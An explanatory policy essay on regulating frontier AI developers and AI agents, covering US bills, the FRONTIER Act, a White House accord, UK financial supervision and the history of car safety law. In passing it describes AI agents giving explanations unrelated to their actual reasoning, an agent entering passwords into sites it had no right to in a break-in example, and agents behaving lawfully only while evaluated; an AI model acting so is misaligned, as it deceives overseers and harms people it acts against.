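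A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory that spends billions of dollars on a powerful model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, that laboratory would avoid the duties reserved for large developers as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million. The trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it because that trigger is based only on spending.

### Bills before Congress

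The American proposal closest to a licence is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Later bills rely more on disclosure and outside audits.

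In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not those on their use and deployment.

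The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the rules on outside auditors, including about an "aggressive auditing regime". Companies do not usually complain about rules they expect to profit from, though a firm that dislikes audits can still welcome one federal law in place of several state ones.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that the House referred it to two committees on the same day. The bill has one trigger based on the model and others based on the firm. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

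The proposed FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. A developer is large if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The bill also counts the spending of affiliated companies, so a firm couldn't avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said that tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller innovators (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

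The small-developer gap could still widen. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If training became cheap enough for a firm spending $100 million to build a dangerous model, only Congress could bring that firm into the higher tiers. A laboratory with very high costs but almost no revenue would also stay out of those tiers, since a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds.

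The bill's definition of catastrophic risk borrows from conduct rules by including the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must be on the scale set by the Illinois act, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The developer must plan for this possibility, let an auditor see the plan and report the event if it happens, but the bill does not make the model's act an offence.

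### Who judges whether a model is safe enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the developer can file it without anyone approving the model. The bill would license only auditors.

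Auditors would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and its reports would include models that the company uses only internally.

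The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model when it said it would, but deciding whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of mass death is closer to a political judgement. Under the bill, a private organisation would make that judgement first. The government would have to confirm that the organisation is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and could later revoke the licence. Independence would protect against capture by the industry, but the auditor would still have to decide how to weigh the benefits against the possible deaths.

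If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

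The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar a covered model from sale until the government had tested it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the sale unless the Secretary had grounds to stop it. The FRONTIER Act's approach hinders innovation less and gives officials less scope to delay a product for political reasons. But it requires officials to recognise an imminent catastrophe in time, and no other federal body could restrict a frontier model on that ground if the Secretary hesitated.

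A simpler federal proposal, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would mainly require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover.

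Senate negotiators have also considered letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September on a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that includes this power and lets the company challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also give developers of the most capable models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. By then, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests.

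### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The summary gives no expiry date for this restriction, whereas the June draft would have restored the states' powers after three years. States would keep general laws (such as those against fraud), rules on deployers and users, and laws protecting minors. California's requirement that companion chatbots remind children to take a break would therefore probably survive.

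Supporters want one national standard instead of separate state rules. Frontier developers sell the same model everywhere, and different deadlines and forms in each state would add paperwork without making the model safer. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum. He argued that states have repeatedly protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled.

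Carson's objection is strongest if the federal law is weaker than the laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. It adds yearly audits, shorter reporting deadlines and a power to suspend a model, and its revenue threshold for large developers is far lower. But a state that later discovered a new kind of catastrophic risk could not require developers to address it, and would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act.

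### The White House Accord

While Congress debates, the federal government has relied on promises from companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026. In it, they agreed to some of the same things the FRONTIER Act would require.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported in September | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger firms | Developers of the most capable models | The six signatories |
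| Audit or licence | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Duty of care; negotiators disagree over who tests | An outside auditor |
| Power to stop a model | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | The government, subject to challenge in court | None |
| State law | Overrides state duties on frontier risk | Overrides state AI laws | Leaves it unchanged |

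The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

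These promises could produce results sooner than a statute, which Congress would have to pass and the Commerce Department would then have to implement through detailed regulations. But they reach only companies that chose to sign, and a signatory that missed a date would face embarrassment but no fine. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but there is no set date for the auditors to finish their work.

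## The case for supervising both together

A legal duty does the most good when it falls on someone who understands a risk and can act on it. With AI agents, the person who understands the risk is often not the one who can act on it. In the oak case, the developer may know its model's flaws but not how the furniture maker uses it. A conduct rule would cover the furniture maker and a safety plan would cover the developer, but each had only half of what was needed to prevent the break-in. Advocates of combined supervision want the law to cover both and to make the developer pass on what it knows.

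Reed and colleagues work out this argument for four regimes: British and European rules on online platforms, data protection law, UK financial services regulation and the EU AI Act. All but the AI Act put their duties mainly on the organisation that uses the AI, which can end up answering for risks it neither sees nor controls. A bank may not know about a flaw in an agent it has bought because the supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier never noticed it, or because it appears only when two suppliers' products work together. (Microsoft, which sells AI services to such organisations, funded the research, though the proposals would mean more regulation for suppliers like Microsoft.)

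A rule on one activity can fail to cover a related one. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated the social network X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how well X protected its users from encountering the images, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

### Why looking back works less well

Regulators mostly supervise by looking back at what a firm has done. If a loan officer turns down an applicant unfairly, an investigator can ask why, and the answer may help the bank prevent the next case. An AI agent will also give a reason when asked, but Reed and colleagues warn that the reason may be unrelated to how it reached the decision. The agent may also handle the same case differently the next time. The regulator therefore learns little from a single breach about whether this agent, or a similar one at another bank,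 will repeat it.

A tester can give an AI agent the same loan application a thousand times and count the failures, much as Copyright-Bench did with photographs. Nobody can do this with a human loan officer. But the tester needs access to the system, which a regulator that deals only with the bank may not have.

Penalties after the event can also discourage firms from looking for problems. A bank can plead ignorance if it barely monitors its agent, but close monitoring produces evidence against it. If monitoring for the financial regulator reveals bias, the bank might also be in breach of data protection law and the AI Act.

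Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the user and give developers and deployers duties that reflect what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Contracts could impose some of these duties. British financial rules already require firms that outsource computing to make sure the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to its data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Regulators could also supervise the most important AI suppliers directly.

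Reviewers would supervise the agent while it is running, with live access to its logs and test results and perhaps the authority to suspend it. No human team could read the logs of every agent in a large bank, so other AI systems would have to do much of the monitoring, and someone would have to check those systems too.

Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as those a person would make in the same situation. Courts and professional bodies know how to apply such a standard. But the standard assesses one decision at a time, and Reed and colleagues also point out that agents built on similar models may all behave alike. If one model replaces ten thousand loan officers who each made different mistakes, it may turn away the same sort of applicant at every bank, even if it makes mistakes only as often as they did.

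### Many hands, tools and permissions

Knowledge and responsibility are scattered among developers, deployers and users, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". The AI Act gives each party its own duties, but it depends on parties further down the chain being able to manage the risk with whatever information those further up choose to share.

Amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 deal with part of this. A business that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for tests. But the original provider, which knows most about the system's flaws, can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

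The makers of an agent's tools have even fewer duties. A company that runs the payment service or database an agent relies on is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider under the act, so its duties depend largely on contracts.

Tools and surroundings can matter as much as the model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first attempt lost money, but the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices with newer models and better oversight tools. The same system then ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test of the model alone would have given the same result for both offices.

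Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to look beyond the model to the tools an agent can use and the permissions it has. In the oak case, the software company could have blocked the agent from typing passwords into sites where the furniture maker had no account. That would have stopped the break-in without any retraining, whatever the model's tendencies. They also suggest that a central body such as the EU's AI Office should pool what different parties report, since some risks arise between agents and no single firm can see them. A register of agents could help.

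### How Britain regulates financial firms

British financial regulation already combines supervision of firms with rules on conduct. Firms need authorisation to operate, and the Consumer Duty then requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value. The Senior Managers Regime also makes individual managers accountable. *The Mills Review* (2026) explains that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve these managers and that a written statement sets out each manager's responsibilities. Managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas.

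If a bank's AI agent sells thousands of customers an unsuitable loan, the bank has failed them just as if its clerks had sold the loans. The FCA can also ask the manager in charge how the bank tested the agent, who was watching it and why nobody stopped it. Personal responsibility matters because a fast-growing firm may treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager whose own career is at risk will find that harder to do.

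None of this required an AI statute. The FCA does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage the risks under existing ones, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). But the authorised firm is the bank that uses or deploys the AI, while the company that trained the model needs no authorisation to train it.

Britain can regulate some of those companies through its regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse its incident response and submit to an annual review. A committee of MPs wants the regulators to use this regime for the major AI and cloud providers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the regime is meant for large-scale disruption, so it would be an awkward way to deal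 with a model that gives slightly worse advice to older customers.

Authorisation also leaves a gap in customer protection. Mills reports that about 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to compensation will not apply. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may have almost none of the protections described above, even if a bank's adviser, whose customers have all of them, would give the same answer. Mills recommends that the FCA review these tools within three to six months and decide whether to move the boundary of regulation.

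### When no responsible person can be found

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, carried out the review for the authority's board, which published it in July 2026. The review arranges uses of AI by how much the human still does. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. At the next level, the AI recommends and the person decides. After that, the AI prepares an action for the person to authorise. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within set limits while the person watches the results.

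Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime works well as long as people make the decisions, but less well once they only approve or observe. Mills warns that the regulator may then be unable "to identify a de facto responsible party" and that managers may be unable to exercise meaningful control.

The words "de facto" matter because a manager's name will still be on the statement of responsibilities. But suppose the supplier updates its model overnight, and the bank's agent starts to refuse loans it would have granted the day before. The manager may have done everything that could reasonably be expected, and would then have a good defence. The bank would still have failed its customers, but no individual would be held responsible. If the FCA punished managers anyway, careful precautions would not protect them, so they would have little reason to take any and good reason to keep AI out of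 their departments.

Mills recommends that the FCA track how much firms delegate, explain what reasonable steps look like, and make firms show that they can detect when a system moves outside its expected limits. Testing would continue after deployment. Mills does not propose replacing the regime, and no firm that responded to the review asked for that.

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA has since reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. Managers still need to know how much supervision is enough. The MPs' committee had asked for comprehensive guidance on this by the end of 2026. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment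 Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

### A licence that loosens with experience

A regulator that does not know how well an AI system will behave can give permission in stages. Suppose a state allowed an AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician would review the AI's decisions afterward. If the record was still good, a physician would then check only a weekly sample.

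Staged permission would be a licence, because the company would need the state's approval to begin, but supervision would depend on what the AI did with real patients. California already links police notices about driverless cars to the permits their makers hold. Staged permission would also spare the regulator from guessing before release which patients the AI would misjudge, because a physician could catch those errors early on, when checking every case is still affordable.

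These numbers would suit acne treatment better than riskier kinds of medicine. If an AI made a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be only about a 39% chance of seeing one among the first 500 patients, so it would probably reach the lightest supervision with a clean record. The errors that slip through are unlikely to be disastrous with a short list of skin treatments, but an AI that prescribed blood thinners would need far more supervised cases. Any such system's record is also weaker evidence of how it will behave after a major update, so a careful regulator would then start the count again.

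### Private regulators with a public licence

Staged permission needs people who can judge the system, and governments have too few of them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments license private companies to do the regulating. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents involving driverless cars. A private regulator would have to show that its methods could achieve that result before it received a licence. Regulated firms would have to hire one of the licensed regulators, which would compete for their business.

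A private regulator of banks might require automatic access to samples of their transactions and use its own AI to look for problems. It would supervise the banks as firms, but its own licence would depend on how their systems behaved in use. It could also work in several countries, with a licence from each, so that a global company would not have to deal with a separate inspectorate in every one. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would keep political choices with elected governments and leave technical methods to people who understand the technology. Hadfield held posts at OpenAI and a university, and Clark worked at Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that would have been customers in such a market.

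Firms that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this through its rules for the private regulators. That could work for fraud, because officials can count fraudulent transactions and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lax regulator and a strict one would have the same perfect record until the disaster. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would judge the precautions of the largest developers, have the same problem.

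### Overlapping duties and shifting blame

Combined supervision costs more. Reed and colleagues give the example of an EU bank that uses AI to score credit applicants. It must already comply with data protection law, the AI Act, rules on investment services and consumer credit, equality law and its national financial regulations, which do not fit together well. If every national regulator also extended its rules to AI suppliers, a developer could face dozens of versions of the same duty, and its home government might object. A very large developer can afford to comply, but a small one may leave the market. Banks would then depend more on the remaining suppliers, which would increase the danger of a single failure affecting all the banks.

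Adding duties can also give firms more excuses. After the break-in at the timber supplier, the furniture maker could say that it trusted the software company. The software company could say that it followed the developer's instructions, and the developer could say that it had warned customers about login pages. All three statements might be true. If the law divides responsibility according to what each party knew and could have prevented, as Reed and colleagues suggest, each party has a reason to argue that its share was small.

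British financial regulation largely avoids disputes over responsibility by making the bank answer to the regulator for the result, whoever supplied the technology. The bank can then take the matter up with its supplier. Combined supervision looks strongest when one party has the main responsibility and the others have narrower duties, above all a duty to pass on known flaws. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a developer sent its customers a warning. This duty would have to cover firms below the thresholds in the developer laws, since the software company between the original developer and the firm using the system will often be one of them.

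The full combination also needs a regulator that already licenses the business. Banks and doctors have one, but a furniture maker does not, and it would be unreasonable to require every business to get authorisation before using an agent to buy supplies. A lighter version is more practical for most of the economy. Developers would have to disclose what they know, software companies would have to set sensible permissions for the agent, and ordinary law would apply to whatever the agent does.

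## How traffic codes and vehicle standards came to be separate

Motor traffic law looks like a settled example of regulating a machine's use separately from its construction. Traffic codes for drivers resemble the conduct rules proposed for AI, and vehicle standards for manufacturers resemble the regulation of AI developers, so both sides of the AI debate can find support in the history of the car.

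Traffic codes and vehicle standards became separate fairly recently. From the 1890s, lawmakers put speed limits and brake requirements in the same statutes and usually held the driver or owner responsible for both. The United States first made manufacturers answer to a federal regulator for the safety of a car's design in 1966.

### Speed limits and brakes in one statute

Until 1896 British law treated a motor car as a road locomotive, and somebody had to walk in front of it. Parliament then freed vehicles under three tons from those rules and limited them to 14 miles an hour. An order that November cut the limit to 12 and added rules on driving and construction. A driver had to keep left when meeting a carriage, and stop if a person in charge of a restive horse raised a hand. The vehicle needed a lamp and two independent brakes, each able to hold two wheels still. *The Motor Laws as They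 Exist*, in *Motors and Motor-Driving*, reprints the act and the order.

Anyone who drove the vehicle on a highway, or allowed someone else to, was responsible for making sure it had those brakes. The order did not prohibit a manufacturer from selling a car with one brake, even though the customer would break the rules by driving it home.

The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* concentrated on the driver. It made reckless driving an offence and required every car to carry a registration number, so that a constable could trace a car that had driven off. The owner then had to help identify the driver. The register of AI agents that Gardhouse and colleagues suggest might serve a similar purpose. Drivers also needed a licence, which mattered mainly because a court could take it away. It was no proof of skill, since a council had to give one to any resident aged 17 or over who paid five shillings,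 unless a court had disqualified that person.

The Act also set a general speed limit of 20 miles an hour. When the council of Blackrock, near Dublin, complained in 1904 about the speed of cars in its streets, the police replied that nobody had exceeded the limit, according to Hansard (1904). The council could ask for a lower limit.

Meanwhile, the minister was still adjusting the construction rules. *The Motor Cars (Use and Construction) Amendment Order, 1925*, in the Edinburgh Gazette, allowed the engine of some heavy steam cars to count as the second of the two required brakes.

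New York's first driving rules came from a private citizen, William Phelps Eno. According to Eno (1909), the city's aldermen would not pass a sensible ordinance, so he persuaded the police commissioner that the police already had the necessary powers. On 30 October 1903 the commissioner approved a folder called "Rules for Driving", and Eno supplied 70,000 copies. The next commissioner stopped issuing it in 1904, and Eno did not get the rules back into force until March 1908. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Rules of the Road* dates their adoption to 1909, but that was the year of Eno's book.

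Most vehicles on New York's streets in 1903 were horse-drawn, and a rule that slow traffic should keep near the right-hand kerb worked equally well for a wagon and a car. A real advantage of conduct rules was that nobody had to define a motor car, or guess what its engine would be like in ten years, to say which side of the street it belonged on. But police had to enforce the rules, and by the end of 1908 the city had 743 officers on traffic duty.

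### The American model code of 1926

American states wrote their own motor laws, which differed enough to confuse people who drove across state lines. As Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover called national conferences on road safety in 1924 and 1926, and the second approved a Uniform Vehicle Code for the states to copy. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) contains a draft from January of that year, made up of three model acts on registering vehicles, licensing drivers and operating vehicles on the highway. Under the draft, new drivers would generally have to pass an examination, and driving faster than 15 miles an hour in a congested district, or 35 in open country, would be presumed unlawful.

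The act on operating vehicles also contained more than twenty sections on size, weight, construction and equipment. Cars needed two sets of brakes, a horn and a windscreen wiper. As in Britain, the offence was driving a vehicle without the required equipment, or owning one and knowingly letting someone drive it. The drafters noted that at least 40 states already required adequate brakes, though only a few specified a stopping distance.

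The draft treated headlamps differently, making it unlawful to sell an electric one unless the state's vehicle commissioner had approved the type. The maker would submit two sets and a fee of $25, and the United States Bureau of Standards or another recognised laboratory would test them. So in 1926 Americans were already considering government approval before sale for one part of the car. Headlamps suited this treatment because a laboratory could measure their beams and because their glare endangered people other than the buyer.

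The UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Act 1930* still punished whoever used a defective vehicle. A further Act in 1934 extended the rules to sellers, making it unlawful to sell or supply a vehicle in a condition that would make its use on the road illegal. Brown quotes the section in the trade paper *Commercial Motor*.

| Law | Rules for the driver | Rules for the vehicle | Who was responsible for the vehicle |
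|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1896 | Speed limit, keep left, stop for restive horses | Two brakes, lamp, bell | Whoever drove it or allowed its use |
| US model code, 1926 draft | Examination, speed limits, rules of the road | Brakes, horn, wipers, lamps | Driver or owner, but also the seller for lamps |
| Britain, 1934 | Driving test, 30 mph limit in towns | Existing construction rules | The seller as well as the user |
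| US federal act, 1966 | None | Performance standards for new vehicles | Mainly the manufacturer |

Compulsory insurance dates from the same period. Constable's *Massachusetts Compulsory Automobile Liability Insurance* records that, from 1 January 1927, Massachusetts required owners to show that they could pay for injuries before they could register a car. Britain required cover for injuries to third parties in 1930. Insurance meant that a victim's compensation no longer depended on the savings of whoever had caused the crash, though it set no rules for driving or building cars.

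### Why design rules came late

Lawmakers could require cars to have two brakes, so they could also have required steering columns that would not impale drivers in a crash. For decades they did not, largely because the people who studied accidents looked for the causes in the driver.

The 1924 conference had a Committee on the Motor Vehicle, under the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The 1925–26 list of committees no longer includes one, but it has a new Committee on Causes of Accidents, whose chairman directed a federation for personnel research and whose secretary was a professor of psychology. The committee found causes much harder to establish than it had expected, according to Roads & Bridges' *not having impact*, and twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data. Without good data, the only explanation available was often a police officer's judgement that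 somebody had been careless, which was often true but incomplete.

The car industry had reasons to encourage this view. An agenda of driver education, better roads and stricter policing required little of the companies that designed the cars. A vice-president of the Chandler Motor Car Company chaired the public relations committee at Hoover's conference, but the ten associations that helped to organise and pay for the conference included railways, insurers and the National Safety Council as well as car makers and motoring clubs. Longreads' *The year that cars took the roads away from pedestrians* (2014), which introduces an essay by Hunter Oatman-Stanford and the historian Peter Norton, therefore overstates the case when it says that the biggest players at the conference "all represented the auto industry".

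Britain also focused mainly on drivers. It published a Highway Code under the 1930 Act. Courts could take a breach of the code into account, but not every breach was an offence. Britain introduced a compulsory driving test in June 1935. Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test* reports that the country then had 2.4 million vehicles and more than 7,000 road deaths a year, or about three deaths per thousand vehicles.

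Research on injuries rather than accidents eventually changed the argument. Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived an aeroplane crash, studied people who had lived through falls from great heights. He concluded in 1942 that survival depended heavily on how the body's surroundings spread the force of the impact. His group at Cornell later applied the idea to cars. In a crash the car hits something, and a moment later the driver hits the inside of the car. Padding, belts and stronger door latches can make that second impact survivable, whoever caused the crash. A legislator could now accept that drivers caused most crashes and still think manufacturers should try to reduce the deaths.

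Manufacturers knew about much of this. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards in its 1956 models, but the industry came to believe that safety did not sell, and it resisted federal standards. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused the industry of knowingly selling dangerous designs, especially the Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors had private investigators look into Nader's personal life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed a safety law within six months, by which time well over a million Americans had died on the roads.

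### Courts reached the manufacturers first

Manufacturers were already subject to some legal constraints before 1966. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, decided by New York's highest court in 1916, concerned a car owner who was thrown to the ground when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, not to MacPherson, and courts then usually let an injured person sue over a negligently made product only if he had a contract with its maker. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that MacPherson did not need one. If a manufacturer could foresee danger from a badly made car and knew that people other than the dealer would use it, it owed those people a duty of care.

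Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held Buick responsible for failing to inspect it, since a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. A software company that builds an agent on somebody else's model is in a comparable position, although testing a model for hidden flaws is far harder than examining a wheel.

*MacPherson* concerned a defectively made car and left open whether a manufacturer had to design cars to protect people in a crash. That question arose in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after Erling Larsen's Corvair hit another vehicle head-on and the steering shaft struck his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, because colliding is not a car's intended purpose. A federal appeals court held that collisions are a foreseeable result of putting cars on the road, so a manufacturer must take reasonable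 care to design against unreasonable injury when they happen. Federal standards for steering columns had taken effect only that January, too late to apply to Larsen's car.

Courts therefore regulated construction before Congress did, and began regulating design at about the same time as Congress. In a lawsuit, a court could examine one wheel or steering shaft after someone had been hurt, but it could not easily set a limit in advance, for every manufacturer, on how far a steering column could move in a test crash.

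### Standards, labels and defect notices

American federal law has regulated vehicles separately from drivers' conduct since 9 September 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. In remarks quoted in National History Day's *NHTSA Creation*, Johnson described one as protecting the driver through safer cars and the other as a way "to achieve safer driving" through state programmes.

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum performance standards that were practicable, met a safety need and were "stated in objective terms". A performance standard specifies what the vehicle must do in a test, such as stop within a certain distance, and lets the engineers decide how. That makes it less likely to freeze a particular technology into law, but someone has to invent a test that measures the right thing and gives the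 same result each time.

Under self-certification, a manufacturer could sell a car without prior government approval. It had to certify that the car met every applicable standard and fix a permanent label on it saying so. The government could inspect factories and records, buy cars to test, and go to court to stop sales. A manufacturer that issued a certificate it had reason to know was false could be fined, but only up to $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series, a small sum for a company the size of General Motors.

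Europe instead adopted type approval. Under a United Nations agreement of 1958 and a European Community directive of 1970, a manufacturer submits an example of a new model to a national authority, which has it tested and checks that the factory can produce matching copies. The manufacturer may sell the model only after the authority approves it, and each car comes with a certificate of conformity. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would treat AI models more like European cars. California's law is closer to the American method, except that the AI developer also writes much of the standard it promises to meet.

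Approval before sale catches some failures, but it can also give false confidence. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The cars had passed approval in Europe and in the United States, where emissions rules, unlike safety rules, require a government certificate before sale. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In 2018 the EU responded with a law that strengthened checks on cars already on the market. The Volkswagen case is a precedent for Hernandez Delgado's worry about AI agents that behave lawfully only during an evaluation.

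The 1966 Act also dealt with defects that no standard covered. A manufacturer that found a safety defect had to send the first buyer a certified letter describing the defect, the risk and the repair needed. If the manufacturer didn't, the Secretary could investigate and order it to send the letter. But the Act did not make the manufacturer pay for repairs once a customer owned the car. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, Congress replaced the Act's section on defects in 1974. The new law required manufacturers to fix defects free of charge, which was the start of the modern recall.

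States could no longer set a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covered. They kept their traffic codes and driver licences. Meeting a federal standard did not excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. The FRONTIER Act would divide power over AI similarly, with frontier developers under federal rules and users largely under state ones.

### Why the regulator turned to recalls

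The agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration at first wanted standards that would force manufacturers to develop better technology, above all airbags or other restraints that worked without the passenger doing anything. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency largely gave up on this during the 1970s and focused on recalls instead.

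They attribute much of the change to the courts. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected, but sent back its rule on automatic restraints because the specification for the crash dummy was not objective enough. Every ambitious standard was open to a similar challenge to its data and test methods. Recalls fared much better because judges were used to deciding whether a particular product was defective. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, an appeals court let the government rely on a significant number of failures without proving their exact cause.

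Politics also helped keep traffic codes and vehicle standards separate. To satisfy the restraint rule, most 1974 cars had an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement that same year. The interlock is the closest thing in this history to the law-following agent that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because it made the car's operation depend on the user doing the safe thing. But it went further than the law, since no state then required adults to wear a belt. People might tolerate an agent more easily if it refused only unlawful requests, but complaints to Congress would still come from its owners.

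Mashaw and Harfst regard the turn to recalls as a loss for safety. A standard improves every new car, while a recall fixes a defect in cars already sold, and many owners never bring theirs in. Their account suggests a risk for developer regulation generally. Even if a legislature gives an agency the power to act before harm occurs, the agency may end up acting mostly afterwards because that is easier to defend in court. Setting standards was also slow. The agency first proposed automatic restraints in 1969, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in 1997, after Congress had intervened.

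### Whether safer cars saved lives

Traffic deaths in the United States fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2010. The rate fell almost as fast before the Act as after it, by an average of about 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966 and about 3.6% a year from 1966 to 2010.

Those figures alone don't clearly show that Congress had any effect. The comparison slightly understates what the Act did, because progress had stopped by the early 1960s and the rate was rising slightly when Congress intervened. Gains also tend to get harder after the easy ones have been made. But better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also helped after 1966, so vehicle standards can't be credited with the whole decline.

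The regulator made its own estimate by comparing what happens to people in similar crashes with and without each safety device, then adding up the results. In a 2015 report for the agency, Charles Kahane put the total at about 613,500 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. The figure includes devices that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so it measures the value of safer vehicles better than the value of the law. It also assumes that people would have driven in much the same way without the devices.

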